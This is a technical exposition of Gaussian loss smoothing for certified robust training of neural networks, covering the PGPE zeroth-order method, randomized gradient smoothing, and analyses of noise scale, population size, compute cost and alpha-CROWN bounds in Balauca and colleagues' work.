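No derivative of $L$ appears on the right-hand side, so the smoothed loss has a gradient even where $L$ jumps. This gradient averages the noise vectors, weighting each by the loss it produced. Vectors that lead to higher losses get more weight, so the average points toward higher loss.

Balauca and colleagues' proof mistakenly puts a minus sign in front of this expression. When $L(\theta)=\theta$, the slope should be 1, and $\mathbb{E}[(\theta+e)e]/\sigma^2$ equals 1 without the minus sign. The mistake is harmless because the rest of the proof uses only the size of the gradient, and their PGPE update has the right sign.

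The same fact matters in robotics, where an objective can jump because a thrown ball either clears a wall or hits it. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, prove that averaging sampled values of $L(\theta+e)\,e/\sigma^2$ gives the correct gradient in expectation despite such jumps, provided the objective grows no faster than a polynomial. Their simplest example is a step from 0 to 1 at $\theta=0$, which has zero slope everywhere except at the step. The smoothed step is $\Phi(\theta/\sigma)$ and its slope is $\phi(\theta/\sigma)/\sigma$, where $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of a standard normal variable. This slope is $0.24/\sigma$ at a distance of one $\sigma$ from the step but only $0.004/\sigma$ at three $\sigma$, so a jump has a noticeable effect on the smoothed slope only within about three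 $\sigma$.

Smoothing also limits how steep the loss can be. Along a direction $u$ of length 1, the slope is $\mathbb{E}[L(\theta+e)\,(u\cdot e)]/\sigma^2$. The product $u\cdot e$ is a single Gaussian variable with standard deviation $\sigma$, whose average absolute value is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$. If $|L|$ is at most $B$ everywhere, then

$$|u\cdot\nabla L_\sigma(\theta)|\;\le\;\frac{B}{\sigma^2}\cdot\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;=\;\frac{B\sqrt{2/\pi}}{\sigma}\;\approx\;\frac{0.8\,B}{\sigma}.$$

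This limit on the slope does not depend on the number of weights. A loss that jumps from $-B$ to $B$ across a flat boundary reaches it exactly, so no better bound holds in general. A similar calculation bounds the curvature by about $0.97\,B/\sigma^2$. Halving the noise therefore doubles the bound on the slope and quadruples the bound on the curvature, and an optimiser needs smaller steps where the curvature is high.

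### How far the theorem goes

Balauca and colleagues claim in Theorem 3.1 that the smoothed loss is continuous and infinitely differentiable if $L$ does not grow too fast, and Lipschitz continuous (its slope has a fixed upper limit) if the weights stay in a bounded region. They also claim that smoothing makes every local optimum less sharp.

The growth condition requires $|L(\theta)|\exp(-|\theta|^{2-\delta})$ to stay bounded for some $\delta$ between 0 and 2, so that $L$ grows more slowly than the Gaussian density decays. Each layer of a ReLU network multiplies the previous bounds by its weights, so the robust loss grows only polynomially in $\theta$ and easily meets the condition.

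The bounded region is necessary because smoothing does not limit the slope of a loss that keeps getting steeper. For example, $\theta^2$ becomes $\theta^2+\sigma^2$, which has the same unbounded slope. Within the region, the theorem gives a Lipschitz constant but does not specify how it depends on $\sigma$. The explicit bound for $|L|\le B$ shows this dependence, allowing a slope of up to $800B$ at $\sigma=10^{-3}$ and $800{,}000B$ at $\sigma=10^{-6}$. The theorem holds for any $\sigma>0$, but very small noise can leave the loss almost as hard to descend as it was.

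The claim about sharpness is the weakest of the three. Balauca and colleagues define the sharpness of a local minimum as the largest difference in loss between the minimum and any point in its neighbourhood, where the neighbourhood extends as far as possible without taking in another minimum. Their proof builds the minimum out of flat-bottomed pits, all centred on the same point, and shows that smoothing makes each pit shallower. A pit of half-width $p$ and depth 1 has a depth at its centre of

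$$2\,\Phi(p/\sigma)-1$$

after smoothing. This is 0.68 for $p=\sigma$ and 0.95 for $p=2\sigma$.

The proof assumes that the minimum is symmetric and that the noise is too small to reach past its neighbourhood. Smoothing with so little noise hardly changes the loss. For example, a pit with a half-width of $4\sigma$ loses less than 0.01% of its depth. To remove a bad minimum, $\sigma$ has to be comparable to the minimum's width, and then the surrounding loss does affect the result.

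The claim can fail when the noise is not small. An example is $L(w)=w^2+0.1\,(1-\cos 20w)$ for $w$ between −1 and 1, a bowl with ripples. The ripples restrict the neighbourhood of the minimum at 0 to a narrow interval, and the minimum's sharpness is about 0.23. Smoothing with $\sigma=0.2$ preserves the bowl's shape but makes the ripples about 3,000 times smaller, too weak to form minima of their own. The neighbourhood of the minimum at 0 then becomes the whole interval, and its sharpness rises to 1. The fault lies in the sharpness measure, because smoothing removed the ripples as intended.

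For asymmetric minima, Balauca and colleagues remark that one only has to use asymmetric pits. This skips a step, because the lowest points of asymmetric pits move by different amounts under smoothing, and the minimum moves with them. Researchers in computer vision have studied this movement for decades, since blurring an image with a Gaussian is the same operation, with the brightness of the image in place of the loss and the position in the image in place of the weights. They call the family of blurred images a scale space. In *Behaviour of image structures in scale-space*, Lindeberg derives how fast a minimum moves as the blur grows. In one dimension, the rate with respect to $\sigma^2$ is

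$$-\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{L_\sigma'''}{L_\sigma''},$$

so the minimum moves towards the side where the curvature is falling. There is no general limit on this speed, and it can become infinite just as a minimum merges with a neighbouring maximum and disappears.

### New minima in several dimensions

The theorem concerns existing optima. Whether smoothing can create new ones depends on the number of dimensions. In one dimension, Gaussian smoothing never increases the number of local extrema, as *Discrete approximations of Gaussian smoothing and Gaussian derivatives* (2023) recounts.

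Non-Gaussian averaging can increase the number of dips. Lindeberg's *Scale-Space for Discrete Signals* gives the example of a signal with one dip, which equals −3 at one point, 2 at its two neighbours and 0 elsewhere. Replacing each value by the plain average of itself and its neighbours gives ⅔, −⅓, ⅓, −⅓, ⅔, which has two dips. The weights ¼, ½, ¼, which are closer to a Gaussian, give ½, ¼, −½, ¼, ½, which still has one.

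In two dimensions, even Gaussian smoothing can create extrema. According to Lindeberg, so can every other non-trivial averaging kernel, so a different noise distribution would not help. He takes his example from Lifshitz and Pizer, who describe two hills joined by a narrow sloping ridge. Turned upside down, this landscape becomes a loss with a shallow basin and a deeper one, joined by a narrow trench that runs downhill from the first to the second. The shallow basin has no minimum because the trench always offers a way down. Smoothing fills in the trench much faster than the wide basins. Once the trench is gone, the shallow basin has a minimum where gradient descent on the smoothed loss can get stuck.

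Lindeberg also gives an exact condition, in terms of third derivatives, for a new minimum to appear together with a saddle point. The function

$$f(x,y)=x^3-6xy^2+y^2$$

meets this condition at the origin, and it has no local minimum anywhere. Averaging it over Gaussian noise in $x$ and $y$ gives

$$f_\sigma(x,y)=x^3-3\sigma^2x-6xy^2+y^2+\sigma^2,$$

which has a local minimum at $(\sigma,0)$ for any $\sigma$ below 1/6. (This $f$ falls without limit, so it could not be a loss as a whole, but a loss can have this shape near a point.)

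A weaker guarantee holds in any number of dimensions. The value of the smoothed loss at a local minimum cannot fall as $\sigma$ grows, because the rate of change of $L_\sigma$ with respect to $\sigma^2$ is half the sum of its second derivatives, and this sum is never negative at a minimum.

In Lindeberg's view, smoothing should remove the ridge before the hills because the ridge is a fine detail. He therefore considers the number of extrema a poor measure of structure in two dimensions and does not regard the new extremum as a defect of smoothing. A similar argument could apply to training, since a trench that disappears under slight noise would be hard to follow with steps of ordinary size. Still, because smoothing can create new minima, more smoothing does not always mean fewer local minima. None of these results shows how often new minima appear in a network with thousands of weights.

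### The one-weight example, smoothed

DeepPoly's lower bound for the network $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w)+1$ is 1 for $w\le 0$ and $w$ for $w>0$. Treated as a toy loss, this bound is lowest just to the right of its jump at $w=0$. Balauca and colleagues plot smoothed versions of this loss. The formulas and figures below come from a calculation independent of their paper.

Averaging the bound over noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ gives

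$$\underline{y}_\sigma(w)=1+(w-1)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{w}{\sigma}\right)+\sigma\,\phi\!\left(\frac{w}{\sigma}\right),\qquad \underline{y}_\sigma'(w)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w}{\sigma}\right)-\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{w}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the gradient, $\Phi(w/\sigma)$ is the average of the original slopes, which are 1 to the right of zero and 0 to the left. The term $-\phi(w/\sigma)/\sigma$ comes from the jump and pushes $w$ to the right, away from the bad side. The ratio $\phi/\Phi$ decreases as $w$ grows, so the gradient changes sign only once and the smoothed bound has a single minimum for every $\sigma$.

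| Noise scale | Minimum of the smoothed bound at | Smoothed bound there | Original bound there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | w = 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | w = 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 1.0 | w = −0.30 | 0.88 | 1 |

Without smoothing, gradient descent from $w=0.6$ with a step size of 0.25 crosses the jump on its third step and then stops moving. With $\sigma=0.5$, the same procedure moves to 0.48, 0.40 and 0.34, and eventually settles at 0.26. With $\sigma=0.1$, it reaches 0.10 after two steps. The gradient there is about −1.5, instead of 1 without smoothing, so the next step moves it back to 0.48. It keeps oscillating because the curvature near the minimum is about 17, which is too high for a step size of 0.25. It would settle with a step size below about 0.12.

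With low noise, the jump also affects the gradient only at nearby points. At $w=-0.5$, well to the left of the jump, the gradient is −0.00001 for $\sigma=0.1$ and −0.33 for $\sigma=0.5$. An optimiser that starts there will get back to the jump only with the larger noise.

Noise of $\sigma=1$ is too strong because it moves the minimum of the smoothed bound to −0.30, on the wrong side of the jump, where the original bound is 1. An optimiser that minimises the smoothed bound would therefore end at one of the worst points of the original. The minimum crosses the jump at $\sigma=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80$. Balauca and colleagues found the same pattern in a second toy function, whose bad minimum extends from −1.5 to 0. Noise of 0.25 left that minimum in place, 0.5 removed it, and 1.0 moved the global minimum far from its original position.

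With moderate noise, the minimum of the smoothed loss lies some distance from the jump, so the original bound is slightly worse there. Suh and colleagues consider this distance an advantage in robotics. In one of their examples, a ball transfers momentum to a pivoting bar, and trying to transfer more and more momentum eventually makes the ball miss. The optimum of the smoothed objective is a safe distance from that point. The benefit is less obvious for certified training, because nobody perturbs the weights of the finished network.

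### Evidence on the right amount of noise

The noise has to be large enough to remove bad minima and small enough to leave the good ones roughly in place. Balauca and colleagues analyse this with a loss made of flat steps. If such a loss is stretched by some factor and $\sigma$ is multiplied by the same factor, the smoothed loss keeps its shape and is stretched by that factor too, so a feature's width matters only relative to $\sigma$. As $\sigma$ grows, narrow and shallow minima disappear first, and in the limit of infinite noise the smoothed loss is constant. If wide minima are also the good ones, some intermediate $\sigma$ will lead the optimiser to them, but wide minima are not guaranteed to be good.

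Balauca and colleagues plotted the loss of a real network, CNN3, along the direction of the DeepPoly gradient. CNN3 is a small network with two convolutional layers and an output layer, and it had been adversarially trained with PGD. They estimated each smoothed value from 128 noisy copies. Without smoothing, the IBP loss was smooth, but the CROWN-IBP and DeepPoly losses were jagged, and DeepPoly's had an undesirable local minimum. Smoothing with $\sigma=10^{-6}$ made that minimum only slightly shallower. At $5\times10^{-5}$, the minimum was gone and both jagged losses were much smoother. At $5\times10^{-4}$, the losses were almost flat, which Balauca and colleagues took as a sign of too much smoothing.

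In their training runs, larger values worked better. They trained with PGPE for 50 epochs from several starting values of $\sigma$, which PGPE then adjusts. Starting values between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-2}$ worked best, and the exact value made little difference within that range. Much smaller and much larger values both gave poor results. The noise level that looked excessive in the plots, $5 \times 10^{-4}$, is half the smallest value in the best range.

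One reason for the mismatch is that the plots show only a short stretch of the loss. A curve that varies over distances of about $\sigma$ looks flat in a window much narrower than $\sigma$. In the one-weight example with $\sigma=0.5$, the original bound falls from 1 to almost 0 between $w=-0.01$ and $w=0.01$, while the smoothed bound changes by only 0.006. The smoothed bound would look flat on a plot, but its gradient of −0.3 leads the optimiser to the minimum. Training also covers much longer distances than such a window. In their standard certified training, Adam's learning rate starts at $5\times10^{-5}$, which is roughly how far Adam moves each weight per step, so a weight that keeps moving in one direction travels $10^{-3}$ in about 20 steps.

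The plots also show the loss along a single direction, while the noise moves the weights in every direction. The length of the noise vector is close to $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ for a network with $n$ weights. For CNN3 on MNIST, with 5,200 weights, this length varies by only about 1% from sample to sample. At $\sigma=10^{-3}$, nearly every noisy copy lies about 0.07 from the current weights, but the distance moved along the plotted line is typically only about 0.001. The smoothed curve therefore mostly averages the loss at points that the unsmoothed curve does not show.

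| Network | Weights | Length of noise, σ = 5×10⁻⁵ | σ = 10⁻³ | σ = 10⁻² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN3-tiny (MNIST) | 1,100 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| CNN3 (MNIST) | 5,200 | 0.004 | 0.07 | 0.7 |
| CNN5 (MNIST) | 166,000 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 4 |
| CNN5-L | 1.25 million | 0.06 | 1.1 | 11 |

This makes one-dimensional intuition unreliable for some features of the loss. For example, a ball-shaped pit around the current weights of CNN3 with a radius of 0.05 extends 50 standard deviations of the noise at $\sigma=10^{-3}$. In one dimension, smoothing would leave such a pit intact. With 5,200 weights, almost no noisy copy lands inside it, so it disappears from the smoothed loss. The number of weights doesn't change how smoothing affects a jump across a flat boundary, because only the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry the weights across, and its standard deviation is always $\sigma$. How much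 noise is enough therefore depends on whether jumps or enclosed pits cause most of the trouble, and a plot of the loss along one line cannot distinguish them.

Sampling also affects the choice of $\sigma$. With a population of only 32 noisy copies, Balauca and colleagues found that larger $\sigma$ smoothed the broad shape of the loss but left more small-scale noise in the estimate, because the copies were further apart and their losses differed more. When $\sigma$ is very small, the gradient estimate can also be noisy, because its formula divides by $\sigma^2$, which magnifies any difference in loss that comes from a jump. Suh and colleagues prove an upper bound on the variance of the estimated gradient that grows as $1/\sigma^2$. This bound describes the worst case, and on a loss without jumps, comparing pairs of opposite perturbations avoids the growth.

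The training runs are better evidence for choosing $\sigma$ than the plots because they measure the outcome that matters. But they cover only PGPE, and a value that suits a small network may not suit a large one. Balauca and colleagues also start RGS from $10^{-3}$ on every network, up to CNN5-L with its 1.25 million weights, where the noise vector is about 15 times as long as in CNN3. The weight vector also gets longer as the number of weights grows, so a longer noise vector alone does not mean stronger smoothing. But standard initialisation makes individual weights smaller in layers with more inputs, so the same $\sigma$ can be a larger relative change in a wider network.

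## The zeroth-order method: training from loss values alone

The gradient of the smoothed loss is an average of noise vectors weighted by the loss, so an optimiser can estimate it without differentiating anything. Balauca and colleagues do this with policy gradients with parameter-based exploration (PGPE), a reinforcement learning method that trains a controller using the rewards from its attempts at a task. Sehnke, Osendorfer and colleagues developed PGPE in *Parameter-exploring Policy Gradients* (2010) because the usual methods add noise to every action, which makes the gradient estimate noisier as attempts get longer. PGPE instead adds noise to the controller's parameters once, at the start of each attempt, and then runs the controller without further noise. In certified training, the network's weights replace the controller's parameters, and the robust loss replaces the reward, with its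 sign reversed because training minimises the loss.

### The algorithm

PGPE maintains the current weights $\theta$ and a noise scale $\sigma_i$ for each weight. One update takes five steps:

1. Draw $N$ noise vectors $e_1,\dots,e_N$, where entry $i$ has standard deviation $\sigma_i$.
2. For each vector, compute the robust loss of a batch of images at $\theta+e_k$ and at $\theta-e_k$. Call the two values $L_k^+$ and $L_k^-$.
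3. Multiply each noise vector by the difference $L_k^+-L_k^-$, average the results, and move $\theta$ in the opposite direction.
4. Adjust each $\sigma_i$ by comparing the mean of $L_k^+$ and $L_k^-$ with a baseline $b$, which is a running average of earlier losses.
5. Update the baseline with the new losses.

Every noise vector produces two copies of the network, so the population size is $2N$. The estimate behind the third step is

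$$\frac{\partial L_\sigma}{\partial\theta_i}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{e_{k,i}\,(L_k^+-L_k^-)}{2\sigma_i^2},$$

and the one behind the fourth is

$$\frac{\partial L_\sigma}{\partial\sigma_i}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\Big(\frac{L_k^++L_k^-}{2}-b\Big)\frac{e_{k,i}^2-\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i^3}.$$

Sehnke and colleagues use a step size proportional to $\sigma_i^2$ in both updates. This cancels the division by $\sigma_i^2$ in the first update, so very small noise does not cause very large steps.

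The one-weight network $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w)+1$ shows how the zeroth-order estimate handles a jump in the loss. DeepPoly's lower bound, treated as the loss, is 1 for $w\le 0$ and $w$ for $w>0$. At $w=0.1$ the ordinary gradient is 1, so gradient descent moves $w$ to the left, over the jump. With $\sigma=0.5$ and a noise value of 0.3, the two perturbed copies of $w$ are 0.4 and −0.2, with losses of 0.4 and 1. The estimate is $0.3\times(0.4-1)/0.5=-0.36$, which moves $w$ to the right. A noise value of 0.05 is too small to reach the jump and gives +0.01. The average over all noise values is −0.20, the exact slope of the smoothed loss at that point.

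### What the symmetric pairs cancel

Where the loss is smooth, with gradient $g$ and matrix of second derivatives $H$,

$$L(\theta\pm e)=L(\theta)\pm g\cdot e+\tfrac12 e^\top He\pm\dots$$

In the difference $L^+-L^-$, the value $L(\theta)$ and the curvature term cancel, leaving $2\,g\cdot e$ and smaller terms of odd order.

Cancelling $L(\theta)$ matters most. A single unpaired sample estimates the gradient as $L(\theta+e)\,e/\sigma^2$, which contains the term $L(\theta)\,e/\sigma^2$. This term has mean zero, so it only adds noise. With a loss of 0.5 and $\sigma=10^{-3}$, the noise in each entry of the gradient estimate has a standard deviation of 500. Averaging over 256 independent samples only reduces this to 31.

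Subtracting a baseline from each loss also shrinks the term. It leaves the average estimate unchanged because the noise has mean zero. Suh and colleagues subtract the loss at the unperturbed parameters, which removes $L(\theta)$ but not the curvature. The simplest form of PGPE subtracts the running average of earlier rewards, and Sehnke and colleagues warn that this misleads when the rewards are strongly skewed. Suppose nine noisy copies have a loss of 0.5 and a tenth has 5.5. The average is 1.0, so the update moves towards all nine better-than-average copies, even though they have the same loss. Sampling in pairs avoids this because it compares each copy only with the other in its pair.

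Sehnke and colleagues checked that the benefit comes from the symmetry, not from the extra sample. On a simulated ship-steering task, symmetric pairs learned faster than single samples, and two independent samples per update did worse than either. Pairs and single samples eventually found the same solution on this easy task. On a harder task, making a cube of springs walk, pairs learned faster and reached a higher final reward.

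The pairs help less with the noise scale $\sigma$. Both members are equally likely under any $\sigma$, so their difference carries no information about it, and PGPE must use the baseline instead. Sehnke (2013) notes in *Efficient Baseline-free Sampling in Parameter Exploring Policy Gradients* that $\sigma$ therefore remains vulnerable to skewed rewards.

The $\sigma$ update also has a different aim from smoothing. The exact derivative is

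$$\frac{\partial L_\sigma}{\partial\sigma_i}=\sigma_i\,\frac{\partial^2 L_\sigma}{\partial\theta_i^2},$$

so descent reduces the noise wherever the smoothed loss curves upwards, as it does around a minimum. For example, the loss $\theta^2$ becomes $\theta^2+\sigma^2$ after smoothing, and descent drives $\sigma$ to zero. This can be useful late in training, when smoothing mainly displaces the minimum, but it can also remove the noise while jumps still obstruct the optimiser. Sehnke and colleagues found little benefit from adapting $\sigma$ on the walking task, where it slightly slowed learning at first and made no difference later.

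### The cost of having no gradients

Back-propagation computes the derivative with respect to every weight using about as much computation as a few evaluations of the loss. In PGPE, a pair of evaluations yields only the slope along one random direction. A population of 256 gives 128 directions, and the estimated gradient is a weighted sum of those 128 noise vectors, so it has no component outside the subspace they span. Balauca and colleagues note that covering every dimension would require a population of twice the number of weights, which is about 10,400 for CNN3 on MNIST and 332,000 for CNN5.

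A calculation independent of their paper shows how far the estimate is from the true gradient. Assume that the loss is linear over the range of the noise, with a gradient $g$ of length 1, and that all $d$ weights have the same $\sigma$. Write $z_k=e_k/\sigma$, so that every entry of $z_k$ is a standard normal variable. The difference $L_k^+-L_k^-$ equals $2\sigma\,(g\cdot z_k)$, and the estimate becomes

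$$\hat g=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^N (g\cdot z_k)\,z_k.$$

Its component along $g$ is the average of $(g\cdot z_k)^2$, which has mean 1. Its squared length is a double sum over pairs of noise vectors, divided by $N^2$. Each of the $N$ terms that match a vector with itself has mean $d+2$, and each of the $N(N-1)$ other terms has mean 1, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g\|^2=\frac{N(d+2)+N(N-1)}{N^2}=1+\frac{d+1}{N}.$$

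Both quantities stay close to their means when $d$ and $N$ are large. The cosine of the angle between $\hat g$ and $g$ is therefore about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(d+1)/N}}.$$

With 128 directions, this cosine is 0.323 for CNN3-tiny (1,100 weights), 0.155 for CNN3 (5,200) and 0.028 for CNN5 (166,000), where 1 would mean perfect alignment. For CNN3, the random part of the estimate is more than six times as long as the useful part.

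Weighting the same noise vectors differently would hardly help, because even the best vector in a random 128-dimensional subspace has a cosine of about $\sqrt{128/d}$ with the gradient, which is 0.157 for CNN3. Jumps and curvature in real losses add more noise, so these figures are optimistic.

PGPE can still make progress because the errors of successive updates are independent and partly cancel. If the true gradient stayed the same for 100 updates, their sum would combine 12,800 directions, and its cosine with the true gradient would be 0.84 for CNN3. Low alignment therefore requires many small steps, and each step takes a lot of computation. Training on the 60,000 MNIST images for 150 epochs (passes through the training set) with a population of 256 requires bounding the network's output 2.3 billion times, once for each image and noisy copy in every epoch.

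For CNN3 on MNIST, this takes 0.09 GPU-hours per epoch with IBP, 0.28 with CROWN-IBP and 3.60 with DeepPoly. So a full DeepPoly run takes about 540 GPU-hours for a network with 5,200 weights.

An earlier version of the paper by Balauca and colleagues reports a complete PGPE run on CNN5 at radius 0.1. It took over three weeks on eight GPUs, at a cost of roughly $10,000, and the network reached a certified accuracy of 96.98%. By the calculation above, the cosine of each update was only about 0.03, so poor alignment did not prevent a good result. The run did begin from an adversarially trained network, which left PGPE with less to find. (The published version only estimates the cost of training CNN5 this way, from a single epoch.)

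### How much a larger population helps

Balauca and colleagues trained CNN3 on MNIST with DeepPoly and population sizes from 64 to 1,024. The table gives their accuracies in percent, with the cosine calculated above.

| Population | Cosine | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy | Gain in certified accuracy | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 97.14 | 94.02 | – | – |
| 64 | 0.078 | 97.22 | 94.07 | 0.05 | 88 |
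| 128 | 0.110 | 97.22 | 94.13 | 0.11 | 160 |
| 256 | 0.155 | 97.30 | 94.19 | 0.17 | 304 |
| 512 | 0.217 | 97.27 | 94.22 | 0.20 | 596 |
| 1,024 | 0.299 | 97.43 | 94.50 | 0.48 | 1,192 |

These accuracies do not match the main results for the same network and dataset, where CNN3 trained with DeepPoly and PGPE certifies 91.53% at radius 0.1 and 74.28% at radius 0.3. Both are below the 94.02% that the network in this experiment certified before PGPE began. Balauca and colleagues do not give the radius for this experiment, and the starting network may also have been different, so this experiment's accuracies are useful only for measuring the gain over the starting network.

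Certified accuracy rises with every increase in population size, but the gains are small. On 10,000 test images, the total gain was 5 images with a population of 64, 20 with 512 and 48 with 1,024. Over half of the improvement comes from the last doubling, so the apparent benefit depends heavily on one run. Balauca and colleagues call the improvement significant. The consistent rise supports a real effect, but differences of a few images between neighbouring population sizes could easily be due to chance.

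The training loss is better evidence. It fell much more slowly with smaller populations, as expected from the alignment figures. The run with 64 samples is not quite comparable, because Balauca and colleagues had to lower its learning rate to keep it stable.

The table also doesn't show how best to use a fixed compute budget. The run with 1,024 samples took about four times as much compute as the one with 256, and a longer run at 256 might have gained as much. On a perfectly linear loss, the longer run and the 1,024-sample run would be nearly equivalent, because four small updates at 256 use as many directions as one update at 1,024. Balauca and colleagues chose 256 for their main experiments to limit compute, although the estimated loss looked smooth along the gradient direction only with 512 or more samples.

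### The training recipe

Balauca and colleagues start every PGPE run from a network trained adversarially with PGD, because training from random weights would take too long.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Population size | 256 |
| Initial noise scale | 10⁻³ for every weight |
| Length of training | 150 epochs |
| Batch size | 512 on MNIST, 128 on CIFAR-10 |
| Learning rate | 0.0003, multiplied by 0.4 after epoch 110 and again after epoch 130 |
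| Gradual increase of the radius | first 50 epochs, only for radius 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 |

At the smaller radii, training uses the full radius from the first step, which works because the starting network is already fairly robust. The initial noise is far below the 2.0 that Sehnke and colleagues used for all their control tasks. Their controllers started from random parameters and had to explore widely. Noise that large would destroy a trained classifier.

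The same earlier version of the paper lists the accuracy of PGD-trained CNN3 networks, which are presumably the starting points. MN-BaB certified all the networks below, and the figures are percentages.

| Dataset and radius | Natural, PGD | Natural, after PGPE with DeepPoly | Certified, PGD | Certified, after PGPE with DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.43 | 97.44 | 87.27 | 91.53 |
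| MNIST, 0.3 | 96.08 | 91.05 | 75.14 | 74.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 60.35 | 54.17 | 34.62 | 38.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.18 | 31.37 | 7.90 | 22.19 |

PGPE raised certified accuracy in three of the four settings but somewhat reduced natural accuracy. In the fourth, MNIST at radius 0.3, both accuracies were lower after 150 epochs, possibly because PGPE minimises a loss built from DeepPoly's bounds, while MN-BaB can certify many images on which those bounds fail. A small adversarially trained network can thus have good certified accuracy despite a high DeepPoly loss, and training to reduce that loss may lower its certified accuracy. It is worth running the final verifier on the starting network before using several hundred GPU-hours to improve it.

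If the loss swings or diverges during training, the population is probably too small for the learning rate, as happened with 64 samples. A larger population or smaller steps can fix this. A loss that falls steadily but very slowly also suggests too few samples. Plotting the estimated smoothed loss along the gradient direction can help check this. If the curve is jagged, sampling noise is hiding the shape of the loss. If a pilot run of 50 epochs ends with high training and validation losses, the noise scale may be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

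### Training with alpha-CROWN

Since PGPE uses only loss values, it can train on bounds that come from an optimisation of their own. Balauca and colleagues tried this with alpha-CROWN, which optimises the lower slope $\lambda$ of each unstable ReLU. In the usual procedure, as *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes it, the slopes start at CROWN's values and take a fixed number of gradient steps, and a last backward pass with the resulting slopes gives the bound. Balauca and colleagues use a much shorter version. They start every slope at 0.5 and take one step of size 0.5 per batch, after which all slopes are 0 or 1. (This suggests that the optimiser uses only the sign of the gradient, as Adam does on its first step.)

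DeepPoly's slopes are also 0 or 1, so the two methods differ only in which value they pick. DeepPoly's area rule ignores a ReLU's role in the network, while the slope step takes account of the output. For $y=-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with $x$ in $[-1,3]$, the true maximum is 0, and the upper bound is the largest value of $-\lambda x$. DeepPoly picks slope 1 and gets a bound of 1. At slope 0.5 the bound is 0.5 and falls as the slope falls, so the slope step moves the slope to 0, where the bound is exact.

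One step can also miss most of the improvement alpha-CROWN offers. For $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ over the same range, the upper line is $\tfrac34(x+1)$, and the bound is $3-3\lambda$ for slopes up to ¾ and $\lambda$ above that. The best slope, ¾, gives a bound of 0.75. Starting from 0.5, the step overshoots to 1, where the bound is 1, the same as DeepPoly's. In a network with many unstable ReLUs, all the slopes move at once, and the resulting bound can be looser than DeepPoly's on some inputs. However, Balauca and colleagues report that the bounds are tighter overall, and that more and smaller steps would tighten them further but take more computation.

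They say their version takes twice as much compute as DeepPoly, but their own timings show a larger difference. On CNN3-tiny, an epoch took 5.86 GPU-hours with alpha-CROWN and 1.73 with DeepPoly, 3.4 times as much. The alpha-CROWN run used eight GPUs and the DeepPoly run four, so some of the difference may come from splitting the work across more GPUs. Over 150 epochs, alpha-CROWN takes about 880 GPU-hours and DeepPoly about 260.

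With the tighter bounds, certified accuracy on MNIST at radius 0.1 rose from 85.00% to 85.15%, a gain of 15 of the 10,000 test images. Separately trained networks certify somewhat different sets of images. If these two disagreed on just 225 images, the difference between their totals would have a standard deviation of 15 by chance alone. Random seeds add more variation, as Jovanović and colleagues showed with repeated IBP runs. The result is consistent with either a small benefit from tighter bounds or none. It is also weak evidence about alpha-CROWN at full strength, since the slopes never took a value between 0 and 1.

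### Whether alpha-CROWN needs a gradient-free method

Balauca and colleagues have weak grounds for treating alpha-CROWN as non-differentiable. Any slope between 0 and 1 is valid, so one can optimise the slopes, hold them fixed, and back-propagate through the last backward pass as with DeepPoly.

If the slopes are optimal for the current weights, holding them fixed still gives the correct gradient of the optimised bound with respect to the weights, wherever that bound is differentiable. This follows from the envelope theorem, because a small change in the slopes has no first-order effect on the bound, apart from changes that the limits of 0 and 1 rule out.

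Slopes after a single step from 0.5 are generally not optimal, but they are always 0 or 1, so a small enough change in the weights does not change them, except at points where one of them switches. Between switches, the gradient with fixed slopes is therefore exact. DeepPoly has the same property, and Balauca and colleagues train with it by ordinary back-propagation. If a longer optimisation stops before reaching the best slopes, one could differentiate through the slope steps, which takes more memory and requires second derivatives.

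Lee and colleagues had already trained networks by back-propagation on their tight and smooth relaxation, which also sets its slopes with one large gradient step. This relaxation closely resembles the shortened alpha-CROWN, apart from the random starting slopes and the use of IBP for the intermediate intervals.

Back-propagation with fixed slopes misses the effect of the switches, where the bound can jump. PGPE includes that effect, which is a good reason to use it with alpha-CROWN, but this reason also applies to DeepPoly.

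Training without derivatives matters more for verifiers that provide no useful gradient. Balauca and colleagues suggest training on bounds from branch and bound, which are tighter than DeepPoly's. In principle, PGPE could even use a complete verifier that returns only "certified" or "not certified" for each image. The share of uncertified images is flat almost everywhere as a function of the weights, so back-propagation would give a gradient of zero, but Gaussian smoothing gives the function a usable slope. Each update would require verifying every image in the batch on all 256 copies of the network, and complete verification of a single image can take far longer than computing a DeepPoly bound.

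## The first-order method: averaging gradients at perturbed weights

PGPE needs hundreds of noisy copies of the network because each pair of losses gives the slope along only one direction. When the relaxation is differentiable, back-propagation at a single noisy copy gives the derivative with respect to every weight. Randomized gradient smoothing (RGS) averages a few such gradients, which makes smoothing practical for much larger networks. However, when the loss has jumps, this average is generally not the gradient of the smoothed loss.

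### The algorithm and the recipe

One update takes four steps:

1. Draw $n$ noise vectors $e_1,\dots,e_n$ whose entries have standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. For each vector, compute the robust loss of a batch of images at $\theta+e_k$ and back-propagate to get the gradient there.
3. Average the $n$ gradients.
4. Pass the average to the optimiser, which updates the unperturbed weights $\theta$.

The estimate is

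$$\hat g=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n\nabla L(\theta+e_k).$$

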